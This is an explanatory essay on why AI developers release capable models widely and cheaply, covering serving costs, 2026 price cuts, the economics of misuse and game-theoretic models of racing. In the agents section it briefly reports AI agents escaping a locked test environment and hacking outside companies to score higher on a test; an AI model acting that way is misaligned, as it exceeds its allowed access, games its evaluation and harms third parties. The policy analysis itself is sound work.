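# Why AI developers release ever more capable models cheaply, and whether one firm can hold back

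## What a developer decides when it releases a model

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far, and sell access to them. Each company has a better model every few months and must then decide who may use it, at what price and from what date.

A common argument in AI policy holds that a developer has little choice about how it releases a model. Competition pushes every developer to sell widely and cheaply, even one that believes wide access does harm, and none can abstain alone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), writing from OpenAI, made an early version of this argument. They said that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety, and that preventing this may require the companies to solve a collective action problem. By 2026 people throughout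 the industry were making the same point. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, drew 1,224 signatures from employees of the leading developers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that the signatories acknowledged no single company can realistically slow down by itself.

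### Training, serving and tokens

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers using an enormous body of text until the model performs well, and the developer pays for training before the first sale. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model for a customer, which takes chips, memory and electricity every time. Developers sell by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, and quote prices per million tokens. Buyers can neither store nor resell tokens, as *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) notes, so no second-hand market undercuts the seller.

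*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) puts both costs into one formula. Take a developer that trains a model of *n* parameters on *d* tokens of text and then sells *t* tokens at a price *p* each. Training takes about 6*nd* arithmetic operations and serving takes 2*nt*. If a dollar buys *E* operations, profit is

profit = *pt* − 6*nd*/*E* − 2*nt*/*E*

Only the last cost term contains *t*, so the marginal cost of a token is 2*n*/*E*, however much training cost. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and serving each token takes 2 × 10¹¹. The total cost of serving equals the cost of training only after the developer has sold 30 trillion tokens, three times the number in the training text.

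The formula is crude. Chips serve many customers at once in batches, and bigger batches make each token cheaper but each reply slower. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) centres on this trade-off. For scale, one company hosting Meta's Llama 3 models in 2024 served the 70-billion-parameter version at about 150 tokens a second for 90 cents per million tokens, and the 8-billion version at about 400 a second for 20 cents. Hardware can also run short, and chips serving customers are not available for training.

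The final training run of a released model is only a small part of the fixed cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about a tenth of it going to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. A model stays at the frontier for only months, so the developer soon has to pay again for the next one.

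Sources disagree on how the two costs compare in practice. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts serving at over 60% of major developers' computation by early 2025. But Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which less than a third went to serving customers and most went to research and development, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its revenue over the same six months was $16.3 billion, as Tully reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), so its customers paid more than five times what the computing behind their requests cost.

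Developers increasingly sell agents, which are models set up to carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, without a person directing each step. An agent rereads its earlier work as it goes, so one task can use millions of tokens, compared with a few hundred for a chat reply. Four million tokens would cost $3.60 at the Llama price above, and $60 at the $15 per million that *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* lists for one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. Agents can also act on other computer systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

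### The choices open to the developer

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats access to AI as a matter of degree, to be set by what a system can do and how independently it acts, whereas people usually argue about whether AI should be "open" or "closed". A developer with a finished model has roughly four options, running from closed to open.

The developer can keep the model for **internal use**. This brings in no sales, but the developer can still use the model for its own work. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Holding back a model is therefore different from not developing it. Internal use also doesn't fully protect outsiders, since OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into other companies in July.

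A developer can **limit access** to users whom it or a government has vetted. This option drew attention in 2026 because of Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

A developer can sell **broad access with safeguards**. Anyone who pays may send requests, but the weights stay on the developer's servers, where filters can block some uses. The developer can later tighten the filters, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists these powers as the main contrast with open release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues recorded in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies took this route in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with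 added safeguards.

Or it can **publish the weights**, producing an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run and alter. The developer can then no longer monitor or recall the model, and it loses most of its control over price because other companies can host the same model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. A firm unsure about the harm therefore has a reason to keep the model closed at first and learn more. Developers still publish strong models. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model on a test of hands-on biological knowledge.

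A developer also decides the price and the release date, whichever of these options it chooses. A high price keeps many users out without any vetting. A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a few users and adding more over months. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) places staged release between fully closed and gated models on a scale from Solaiman (2023).

### Who judges the harm, and who bears it

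"Broad access is judged harmful" can mean three things, depending on who does the judging.

Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan noted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). This warning is about advanced AI in general, and a firm can believe it while thinking any particular release is fine.

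Bengio and colleagues, with guidance from over 100 outside experts, found that some harms from general-purpose AI are already documented, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. They made no recommendations about what to release.

A government may see danger in a firm's refusal to supply a model, while the firm sees danger in supplying it. This happened in February 2026, when President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not permit every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI had announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*.

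The argument about competition applies only if the firm is acting against its own judgement. If a company sincerely believes its product is safe, competition isn't needed to explain why it sells it, even if outside experts fear the product.

A firm would sell a product it believes to be harmful mostly because other people bear the harm. Such harm is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a company that could use less dangerous pesticides at higher cost. If it did, buyers might switch to a competitor that uses the cheap kind, and nobody would be better off.

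As a made-up example, suppose a developer earns 100 from a release after its costs. Users get 150 in value beyond what they pay. Outsiders, such as people defrauded or companies hacked with the model's help, lose 400.

| | Developer's account | Society's account |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit | +100 | +100 |
| Users' gain beyond the price | – | +150 |
| Outsiders' loss | – | −400 |
| **Total** | **+100** | **−150** |

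The firm gains 100 by releasing and society loses 150. The externality is the 400; the 150 goes to buyers.

A firm might also care about other people, counting their gains and losses at a fraction *w* of its own. Release is then worth 100 + *w*(150 − 400), or 100 − 250*w*, so the firm can care quite a lot about others and still release the model, as long as *w* is below 0.4. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct materially affects and a stated public benefit. That duty implies a *w* above zero but doesn't set its value.

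Lawsuits and insurance can move some of the 400 back onto the firm, but probably not in the worst cases, where victims would bear any losses that nobody else can pay for. Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, can cover.

### Equilibrium

Caring about outsiders is harder for a developer that has rivals. Economists analyze such situations using the idea of an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. For example, suppose two shops on the same street both open on Sundays. If only one closed, it would lose its Sunday customers to the other, so both stay open. This is an equilibrium, even though both owners would rather have the day off.

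An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. The definition covers only changes that one party makes by itself, so the shopkeepers could still all agree to close, or the town could require them to. The claim that no AI developer can hold back alone means that broad release is an equilibrium in this sense.

### The argument in five premises

1. Serving a trained model is cheap, so rivalry pushes the price toward marginal cost.
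2. Part of the harm from broad access falls on outsiders.
3. A firm that holds back loses revenue.
4. Rivals will soon offer the same capability, so holding back prevents little harm.
5. Capability rises in steps small enough for each release to look acceptable.

*Conclusion:* firms release widely and cheaply, against their own judgement.

The premises support different parts of the argument. Only the claim about price supports the conclusion that firms release models cheaply. Without it, firms might release them just as widely but charge a great deal. If outsiders bore none of the harm, a firm would have much less to object to.

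Low prices can also reduce what a firm loses by holding back. If competition drove the price down to marginal cost, each sale would earn nothing above the cost of supplying it, and a firm that held back would give up almost no profit. The argument therefore holds only if prices are low enough for wide use and margins are high enough that losing customers substantially reduces profit. Anthropic's figures for early 2026 are comfortably consistent with the second condition.

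How much waiting hurts a firm depends on how close its rivals are. Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, described competitive pressure in a forum comment as how much a firm's chance of winning rises with a little more investment in winning, holding the other side's investment fixed. The chance barely rises for a firm far ahead or far behind, but it can rise steeply in a close race. The premise about lost revenue therefore depends on the premise about rivals. If customers have no comparable product to switch to, a firm that waits three months mostly postpones its income, although it still needs money to build the next model.

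Rivals seem to be close. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. Some developers take rivals into account in their safety frameworks, the published policies that tie capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic revised its policy in 2026 so that its promise to delay a dangerous model lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Other frameworks let a firm weaken its protections if a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker ones, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. This allowance is based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to some baseline. The premise about small steps uses the same reasoning, since a new model rarely adds much risk compared with last quarter's models.

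The claims about price and lost revenue are economic: they follow from ordinary assumptions about buyers and sellers, and can be tested against company accounts. The claims about rivals' timing and the size of capability steps are empirical, and whether they are true could change from year to year or differ between fields such as coding and biology. How much harm reaches outsiders is also an empirical question, but that harm is badly measured.

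The decision raises three ethical questions. The first is how much weight a firm should give to outsiders' losses, which is *w* in the example. The second is what makes a release "acceptable", since its risk can look small compared with last quarter's model but large compared with a world that had neither model. The third is whether a firm is excused if a rival would have done the same thing anyway. Someone who thinks a company is responsible for the harm it causes, whatever others would have done, can accept every factual claim in the premise about rivals and still want the company to hold back.

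## Why capable models are sold cheaply, and what low prices do to harm

Suppose two developers sell equally good models for some task, such as fixing a bug in a program. Serving one task costs either developer $2. Each has spent $1 billion on training and expects to serve 100 million tasks before its model goes out of date, so to break even it needs to charge $12 per task, which covers $2 for serving and $10 for training.

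Neither can hold that price. If one charges $12, the other can charge $11.90 and take all the customers, earning $9.90 on each task. The first then drops to $11.80. Each cut is profitable as long as the price stays above $2, because the training money is already spent. The developers stop at $2, where a further cut would lose money on every task, and neither has recovered any of its $1 billion. Economists call this marginal-cost pricing. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the undercutting in 1883.

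A developer that expected prices to fall to the cost of serving the model would not have paid to train it. Developers keep paying for training, so either something is holding prices above that cost or investors are covering the loss, and there is evidence of both.

### What a better model can charge

Now suppose one firm's model is worth $50 per task to a user and its rival's is worth $40. The rival can't charge less than $2, so its best offer leaves the user $38 better off. The better model matches that offer at a price of $12 and wins the sale at a penny less. The firm then earns a margin of about $10 per task, which over 100 million tasks roughly covers the cost of training.

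If serving costs are equal, the better model can charge

price = *c* + (*v*₁ − *v*₂)

where *c* is the serving cost, *v*₁ the value of the better model and *v*₂ the value of the rival's. Only the gap matters. A model worth $500 against a rival's $490 would earn the same $10, and users would keep nearly all of the value.

Suppose the firm thinks the $50 model is too dangerous to sell and offers only a model equal to the rival's. With no gap between the two models, the price falls to $2 and the firm loses its $10 margin. The firm has already paid for training, so withholding the model saves nothing there and gives up the $1 billion. Price competition itself therefore rewards a firm for releasing the next capability step, and the reward matters most to a firm whose other products are no better than its rivals'.

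The rival has the same incentive. It earns nothing with its $40 model, but with a model worth $60 it could charge $12, and the first firm would then have to sell its $50 model at cost. If that happens after 50 million tasks, the first firm will have recovered only half of what it spent on training.

Catching up pays much less than getting ahead. If the rival also releases a $50 model, both prices fall to $2 and the rival still earns nothing, although users gain another $10 a task. In this simple setting, a firm that is behind loses no profit by waiting. Real followers do lose some profit by waiting, because customers don't all switch at once and the leader can run short of chips.

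Users also differ in how much they care about the gap between the two models. Someone with easy tasks might value them at $41 and $40 and would pay at most $3 for the better one. This is one reason developers sell a range of models. In autumn 2026 Anthropic charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, twice as much for Opus 5.5 and five times as much for Fable 5.1, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors.

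### The price cuts of 2026

If the example is right, developers can hold the price of their newest capability, while the price of anything a rival can match falls quickly. That is roughly what happened between July and the end of September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) collects the announcements. Developers charge one price for the tokens a model reads, a higher one for the tokens it writes, and a third, much lower one for "cache reads", which are text the model processed earlier in the same job.

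| 2026 | Model | Input | Output | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol (launch) | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna (launch) | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (launch) | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna (cut) | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (three-month cut) | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (launch) | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 |
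| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (launch) | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol (launch) | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna (launch) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 (launch) | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol (launch) | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 |

*List prices per million tokens. Luna models are OpenAI's small, cheap ones.*

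List prices for the top models didn't change. Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 and Astra were all listed at $10 for input and $50 for output, although Anthropic cut the price of Fable's cache reads by 75%. Just below the top, prices fell sharply. Anthropic listed Opus 5.5 at 40% of Fable's input and output prices and said it performs at the level of Fable 5.1, which was then three weeks old. Woolf used GPT-6.1 Sol and found it comparable to Astra, which OpenAI had launched 26 days earlier at five times the price.

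Anthropic and OpenAI both attributed their price cuts to efficiency. Anthropic said it was "passing these efficiency savings on to our customers", and OpenAI credited better caching and inference (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). This explanation is probably true but incomplete, because a firm without close rivals could have kept much of the saving. Competition forces a seller to pass it on to customers. In the example of two equal models, if both firms' serving cost fell from $2 to $1, the price would also fall to $1.

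It is also hard to explain by efficiency alone why OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% only 34 days after launch. Unless OpenAI found an enormous saving in five weeks, either the launch price was far above the cost of serving the model or the new price is below it. Competition from open-weight models is the more likely cause. In April, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had launched V4 Flash at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. Woolf points out that, on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task, Luna would have been worse value than another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, without the cut.

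The companies were also competing for customers who had begun to watch their AI bills. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate card company Ramp, told Fortune that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war that was making it harder for them to profit. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September and advertised its low price relative to its performance. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that much of that advantage was gone within 24 hours.

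All this came within weeks of both chief executives calling for a coordinated slowdown at the frontier. The September releases didn't strictly contradict those calls, since Opus 5.5 and the new Sol and Luna models offered existing capability at a lower price and were not a major step up. But they suggest a problem for any slowdown that covers only the frontier. If no firm can pull ahead on capability, firms would compete mainly on price, and the most capable models on sale would get cheaper faster.

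### The price of a fixed capability

Prices fell unusually sharply in the summer of 2026, but they had already been falling for years. The price per token at an equal level of performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though unevenly across tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Jean-Stanislas Denain argued in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any given capability level falls fast. A summary of his article, gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), gives the rate as five to ten times a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two years.

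*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports slower price declines. It finds that token prices fell roughly 600-fold from 2020 to 2026, but that the price of an economy model halves only every 1.10 years (a fall of about 47% a year) and that of a mid-tier model every 1.55 years (about 36% a year). Much of the difference probably arises because these rates track a tier of models rather than a fixed level of capability. This year's economy model is better than last year's as well as cheaper, so tracking the tier understates how fast the price of a given capability falls.

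Better hardware explains only a small part of the fall in costs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of five to ten a year, other changes must account for a factor of 3.4 to 6.7. The obvious candidates are smaller models that match older large ones, better software and thinner margins.

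Even so, the best model available does not necessarily get cheaper, and a buyer who always wants the newest model may save nothing. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) assembled what they describe as the largest dataset yet of the prices of running benchmarks. They found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on hard benchmarks came from using more expensive models. Tunguz (2026), an investor, wrote in May that the price of Google's models was tripling each year and that OpenAI's flagship price, after falling, was rising again.

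### What serving costs and what customers pay

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing give more direct evidence that its prices were well above the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. That cost was $2.4 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. This left a gross margin of about 85%, meaning the share of revenue that remains after the direct cost of supply. Palazzolo's headline, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives the same figure. The invented example of a $12 price and a $2 cost happens to give a similar margin, 83%.

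The margin is also recent. Kahn's growth rates, 1,300% for revenue and 135% for serving costs, imply that serving took about 88 cents of each dollar of revenue a year earlier. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI cites press reports of a 40% gross margin. Anthropic's margin widened greatly while the price of a given level of capability was falling across the industry, which makes sense if customers were paying for how much better its models were than the alternatives.

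The price war has had only a modest effect on Anthropic so far. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5% of the third quarter's $17.0 billion. Opus 5.5 arrived eight days before the quarter ended, so most of the effect of its lower price will show up later. Adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because computing became more expensive.

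A developer can earn a wide margin on each task and still lose money, because it has to pay for research. Anthropic lost $567 million on operations in the third quarter. The second quarter was its only profitable one of the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to accounts relayed by Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The developers earn a good deal on their current models, but they spend it on the next ones, and investors cover the rest. A firm in that position can't easily give up the margin on its newest model, even for a few months.

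Anthropic's 85% is an average across very different sales channels. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their own cloud customers, and these sales bring in over 40% of Anthropic's revenue. The three companies also finance Anthropic and sell it computing power. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each one or earns through each. Outsiders therefore can't work out which sales are profitable.

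### How close to zero is the cost of one more task?

Scarce chips kept the marginal cost of AI well above zero in 2026, although people who make the argument about competition often describe it as near zero. A $2 serving cost assumes that a chip is idle. Anthropic's third-quarter loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, half of the quarter's computing bill. Such computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). When every chip is busy, a developer that wants to serve one more task must rent at these prices or take a chip away from research. If it takes the chip from research, the real cost of the task is what the chip would have been worth there.

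The chip shortage also weakens price competition. A firm gains nothing by undercutting a rival if it lacks the chips to serve the customers it would win, so even sellers with no advantage over each other can charge more than their costs while the shortage lasts.

Prices could fall much closer to zero if demand disappoints. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due by the end of September 2027. Tully examined seven of its contracts, worth $630 billion together, and found that Anthropic owes 70% of that money whether or not it uses the capacity. But its customers can mostly cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Once a firm has to pay for a chip regardless, using it costs almost nothing extra, so any price above that small cost is better than leaving the chip idle. Airlines discount empty seats for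 the same reason.

#### Long tasks

Cheap tokens can still add up to a noticeable bill. The $60 quoted earlier for an agent task of four million tokens is too high for most programming jobs, because 96% to 99% of the tokens, by Woolf's account, are cheap cache reads. A job with 3.88 million cached tokens, 80,000 new input tokens and 40,000 output tokens would cost $3.34 on Opus 5, $1.90 on Opus 5.5 and 95 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol. The 43% saving between the two Opus models is close to Anthropic's own figure of around 40%. Each job costs far less than an hour of a programmer's time, but a company running a thousand of them a day on Opus 5.5 would pay almost $700,000 a year.

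The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the burden will persist. Developers increasingly improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Ord thinks this mainly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, so each gain in capability has to be paid for again every time the model is used. Denain accepted this framing but thought the evidence for it was thin. The fast fall in costs also counts against Ord's view over a year or more, but he may well be right about the first months after a release, which matter to a firm deciding whether to release.

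#### Total spending

Lower prices have not led customers to spend less. Woolf reports that Vercel, which routes requests to many developers' models, found that its customers' cost per token had fallen to 43.3% of its April 2026 level by the autumn, while their total spending rose. Their usage must therefore have grown to more than 2.3 times its April level. Mills links a similar finding by Citadel Securities to the Jevons paradox, the observation that when a resource gets cheaper, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on it overall.

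Price is unlikely to be the whole cause. Models also became more capable over these months, and people give a better model more work at any price. But a developer's price cut can still pay for itself. And when people use more than twice as many tokens, they do more of whatever they use them for.

#### Switching and subscriptions

A supplier can charge more when its customers find it troublesome to switch. If switching is as unwelcome as paying an extra $3 a task, a firm whose model is no better than its rival's can charge $5 instead of $2. This protection looks weak in AI. Woolf notes that programmers can try another developer's model by changing a setting, and Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them after each release. Anthropic has tried to keep customers by offering discounts for multi-year minimum spending commitments. At the end of September,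 it had $13.8 billion in contracted future revenue, less than it took in during the third quarter.

Claude subscriptions charge individuals a flat $20, $100 or $200 a month, with higher usage limits on the more expensive plans. They brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A subscriber under the limit pays nothing extra for another task, but Anthropic still pays to serve it. At $2 a task, the $20 fee covers ten tasks, so a subscriber who runs thirty gets $60 of computing for $20.

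PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note for investors, goes further and claims that the lowest prices in the market are below serving cost, with private lenders covering the difference. This can't be true of Anthropic's sales on average, given the 85% margin, but some of its plans could still lose money, and other sellers are in a different position. Where the claim is true, prices are lower than they would be if competing firms had to cover their own costs.

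Rivalry pushes prices toward marginal cost only for capability that several firms can supply, and those prices can fall within weeks. The newest capability sells well above cost, so a firm that holds it back loses that profit.

### What low prices do to misuse

Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to try to trick companies into paying false invoices, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $5,000. The average attempt earns $5, so the fraud is profitable only if each attempt costs less than that. At $10 per attempt, the criminal spends $10,000 for every $5,000 success and gives up. At $4, each success costs $4,000 and leaves $1,000 of profit. The fall in price makes the fraud profitable even if the model is no more capable than before.

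In symbols, an attempt pays when

*qV* > *p* + *k*

where *q* is the chance of success, *V* the criminal's gain from a success, *p* the price of the AI used in an attempt and *k* all the other costs, such as the criminal's time and the risk of prison. The example sets *k* at zero. If *k* were $3, the price would have to fall below $2 before any attempt paid.

When *k* is zero, cutting the price from $10 to $4 raises the criminal's return per dollar as much as improving the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400. A safety framework that tests only what a model can do would miss this. Halving the price of a model that has already passed its tests may change the risk about as much as releasing a new model would.

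Lower prices also change who the victims are. At $10 an attempt, attacks pay off only against targets worth more than $10,000. At $4 the threshold falls to $4,000, which brings in smaller companies and many households. These targets are often less able to defend themselves, so attacks on them may succeed more often. But criminals eventually run out of easy targets, and people learn to recognise a trick they have seen many times.

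All this applies to crimes that people commit in bulk for money. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs only one success and isn't after a profit, so the difference between $4 and $10 would hardly matter to them. It would hardly matter to a government's hackers attacking a power grid either. Harms like these depend on whether the model will help at all and who can get access to it. Price matters a little more if the attack needs a very large number of agent runs, and the cost of finding software flaws has been falling. For example, Fable 5.1 has cheaper cache reads and runs on the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.1.

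Safeguards can offset a price cut. If filters stop a fifth of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, and the criminal still pays for all of them, the average attempt is worth $4 instead of $5, so a criminal paying $4 per attempt makes no profit. Anthropic did something similar in September, when it launched Opus 5.5, which made this capability cheaper, with the tier of cybersecurity and biology safeguards it had previously reserved for the more expensive Fable 5.1. But once an open-weight model is good enough for the job, a criminal can use that instead, and anyone can remove its safeguards.

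Developers also lose sales when they stop misuse. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Many of these customers probably did nothing dangerous, since the estimate includes breaches of commercial terms, but a company that enforces its rules strictly still gives up some of this revenue.

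#### What everyone else gains

Most people who use a cheaper model are not criminals. Suppose each of 1,000 ordinary users runs 100 tasks a month when a task costs $10, and 200 when it costs $4. The extra 100 tasks are worth between $4 and $10 each to the user, so each user gains an average of about $3 per extra task, or $300 a month. Together the users gain $300,000 a month, not counting what they save on the tasks they already ran. If the criminal makes 10,000 attempts in the same month, ten succeed. The gain from the extra tasks exceeds the losses from the new crime as long as the average victim loses less than $30,000.

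The criminal's $5,000 is only part of that loss, because a victim may also have to rebuild its computer systems or close for a week. If each victim loses $100,000, the price cut does more harm than good on these numbers. The result depends almost entirely on the number of honest users per attacker and on how much a victim loses beyond what the attacker takes.

Low prices also help defenders, because a company checking its own software for flaws can make the same calculation as the criminal. If one scan in 1,000 finds a flaw that would have cost the company $8,000, each scan is worth $8 on average, so the company would buy scans at $4 but not at $10. Anthropic already sells a service, in public testing, that looks for vulnerabilities in a customer's code and proposes fixes.

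It is hard to say in general whether cheap scanning helps attackers or defenders more. Defenders can read their own source code, and each repair protects everyone who uses the program. But they have to find nearly all the serious flaws, while an attacker needs only one that still works. Someone also has to write and install each repair, and cheaper tokens speed up only part of that work. Because much of a repair's benefit goes to other people, maintainers of widely used software may scan too little even at $4. An AI developer could correct for this by giving them free or early access.

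Keeping prices high for everyone is a crude way to prevent misuse. A $10 price stops the invoice fraud in the example, but it also stops half of the ordinary users' tasks and all of the company's scans. It doesn't stop an attacker with plenty of money, or even the invoice fraud if a rival sells an equally good model for $4.

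## Why firms that all prefer restraint may still race

A developer that keeps its best model off the market risks losing customers to its rivals, so its decision depends partly on what it expects them to do. Game theory is the usual tool for analyzing such decisions.

In a simple example, two firms have each finished a new model. If both hold their models back, each earns 6. If a firm releases its model, it gains 4 in new business and its rival loses 3 as customers leave. The models also do harm, and some of it comes back to the firms through lawsuits, new regulation and damage to the industry's reputation, or because the firms' leaders care about the victims. Each firm loses 2 in this way for every release, whichever firm made it.

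| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Firm releases** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

*The firm's payoff comes first in each cell, then the rival's.*

A firm that releases alone gets 6 + 4 − 2 = 8 and leaves its rival with 6 − 3 − 2 = 1. If both release, each gets 6 + 4 − 3 − 2 − 2 = 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm gets 2 more by releasing whatever its rival does, so both release and get 3 each instead of the 6 each would get if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because a firm that is certain its rival will hold back still gets 2 more by releasing.

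Firms release against their own judgement only if some of the harm reaches or troubles them. If outsiders bore all of it, both firms would earn 7 by releasing together, which beats the 6 from restraint, so neither would want restraint even though society would still have a problem. The harm that reaches or troubles a firm must also be less than the 4 that a release brings in.

### When trust decides

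The first release probably does more harm than the second. The first release of a model that is very good at finding software flaws gives attackers a capability they didn't have, while a second, similar model mostly gives them another place to buy it. Suppose the first release harms each firm by 5 and the second by only 1.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds back** | 6, 6 | −2, 5 |
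| **Firm releases** | 5, −2 | 1, 1 |

Now a firm does best by copying its rival. If the rival holds back, the firm gets 6 by holding back and 5 by releasing. If the rival releases, the firm gets 1 by releasing and loses 2 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual release are both equilibria, but both firms prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

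If a firm thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 8*p* − 2 and releasing is worth 4*p* + 1, so holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above 75%. A firm that is 70% sure will release, even if both firms sincerely want to wait. Extra rivals make restraint much harder. If any single release does the damage of a first release, a firm with three rivals needs all three to hold back. Even if each is 90% likely to do so, and they decide independently, the chance that all three hold back is only 73%, which is below the 75% needed.

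To get restraint in the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to lower the payoff from releasing by at least 2. In the stag hunt, good evidence that the others are holding back is enough. Askell and colleagues note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that the stag hunt is the easier problem, since any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma solves it too. They add that repeated dealings can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt, because a firm that releases now may lose its rival's cooperation later.

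Which game are AI developers in? *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, answers for two sides deciding whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Winning is worth *W*, a catastrophe costs everyone *D*, and whatever gets built causes a catastrophe with probability *q*. Building while the other side pauses is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, and a joint pause is worth zero. Building alone therefore stops paying once

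*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The game is a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe is above that line. The line is at 10% if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

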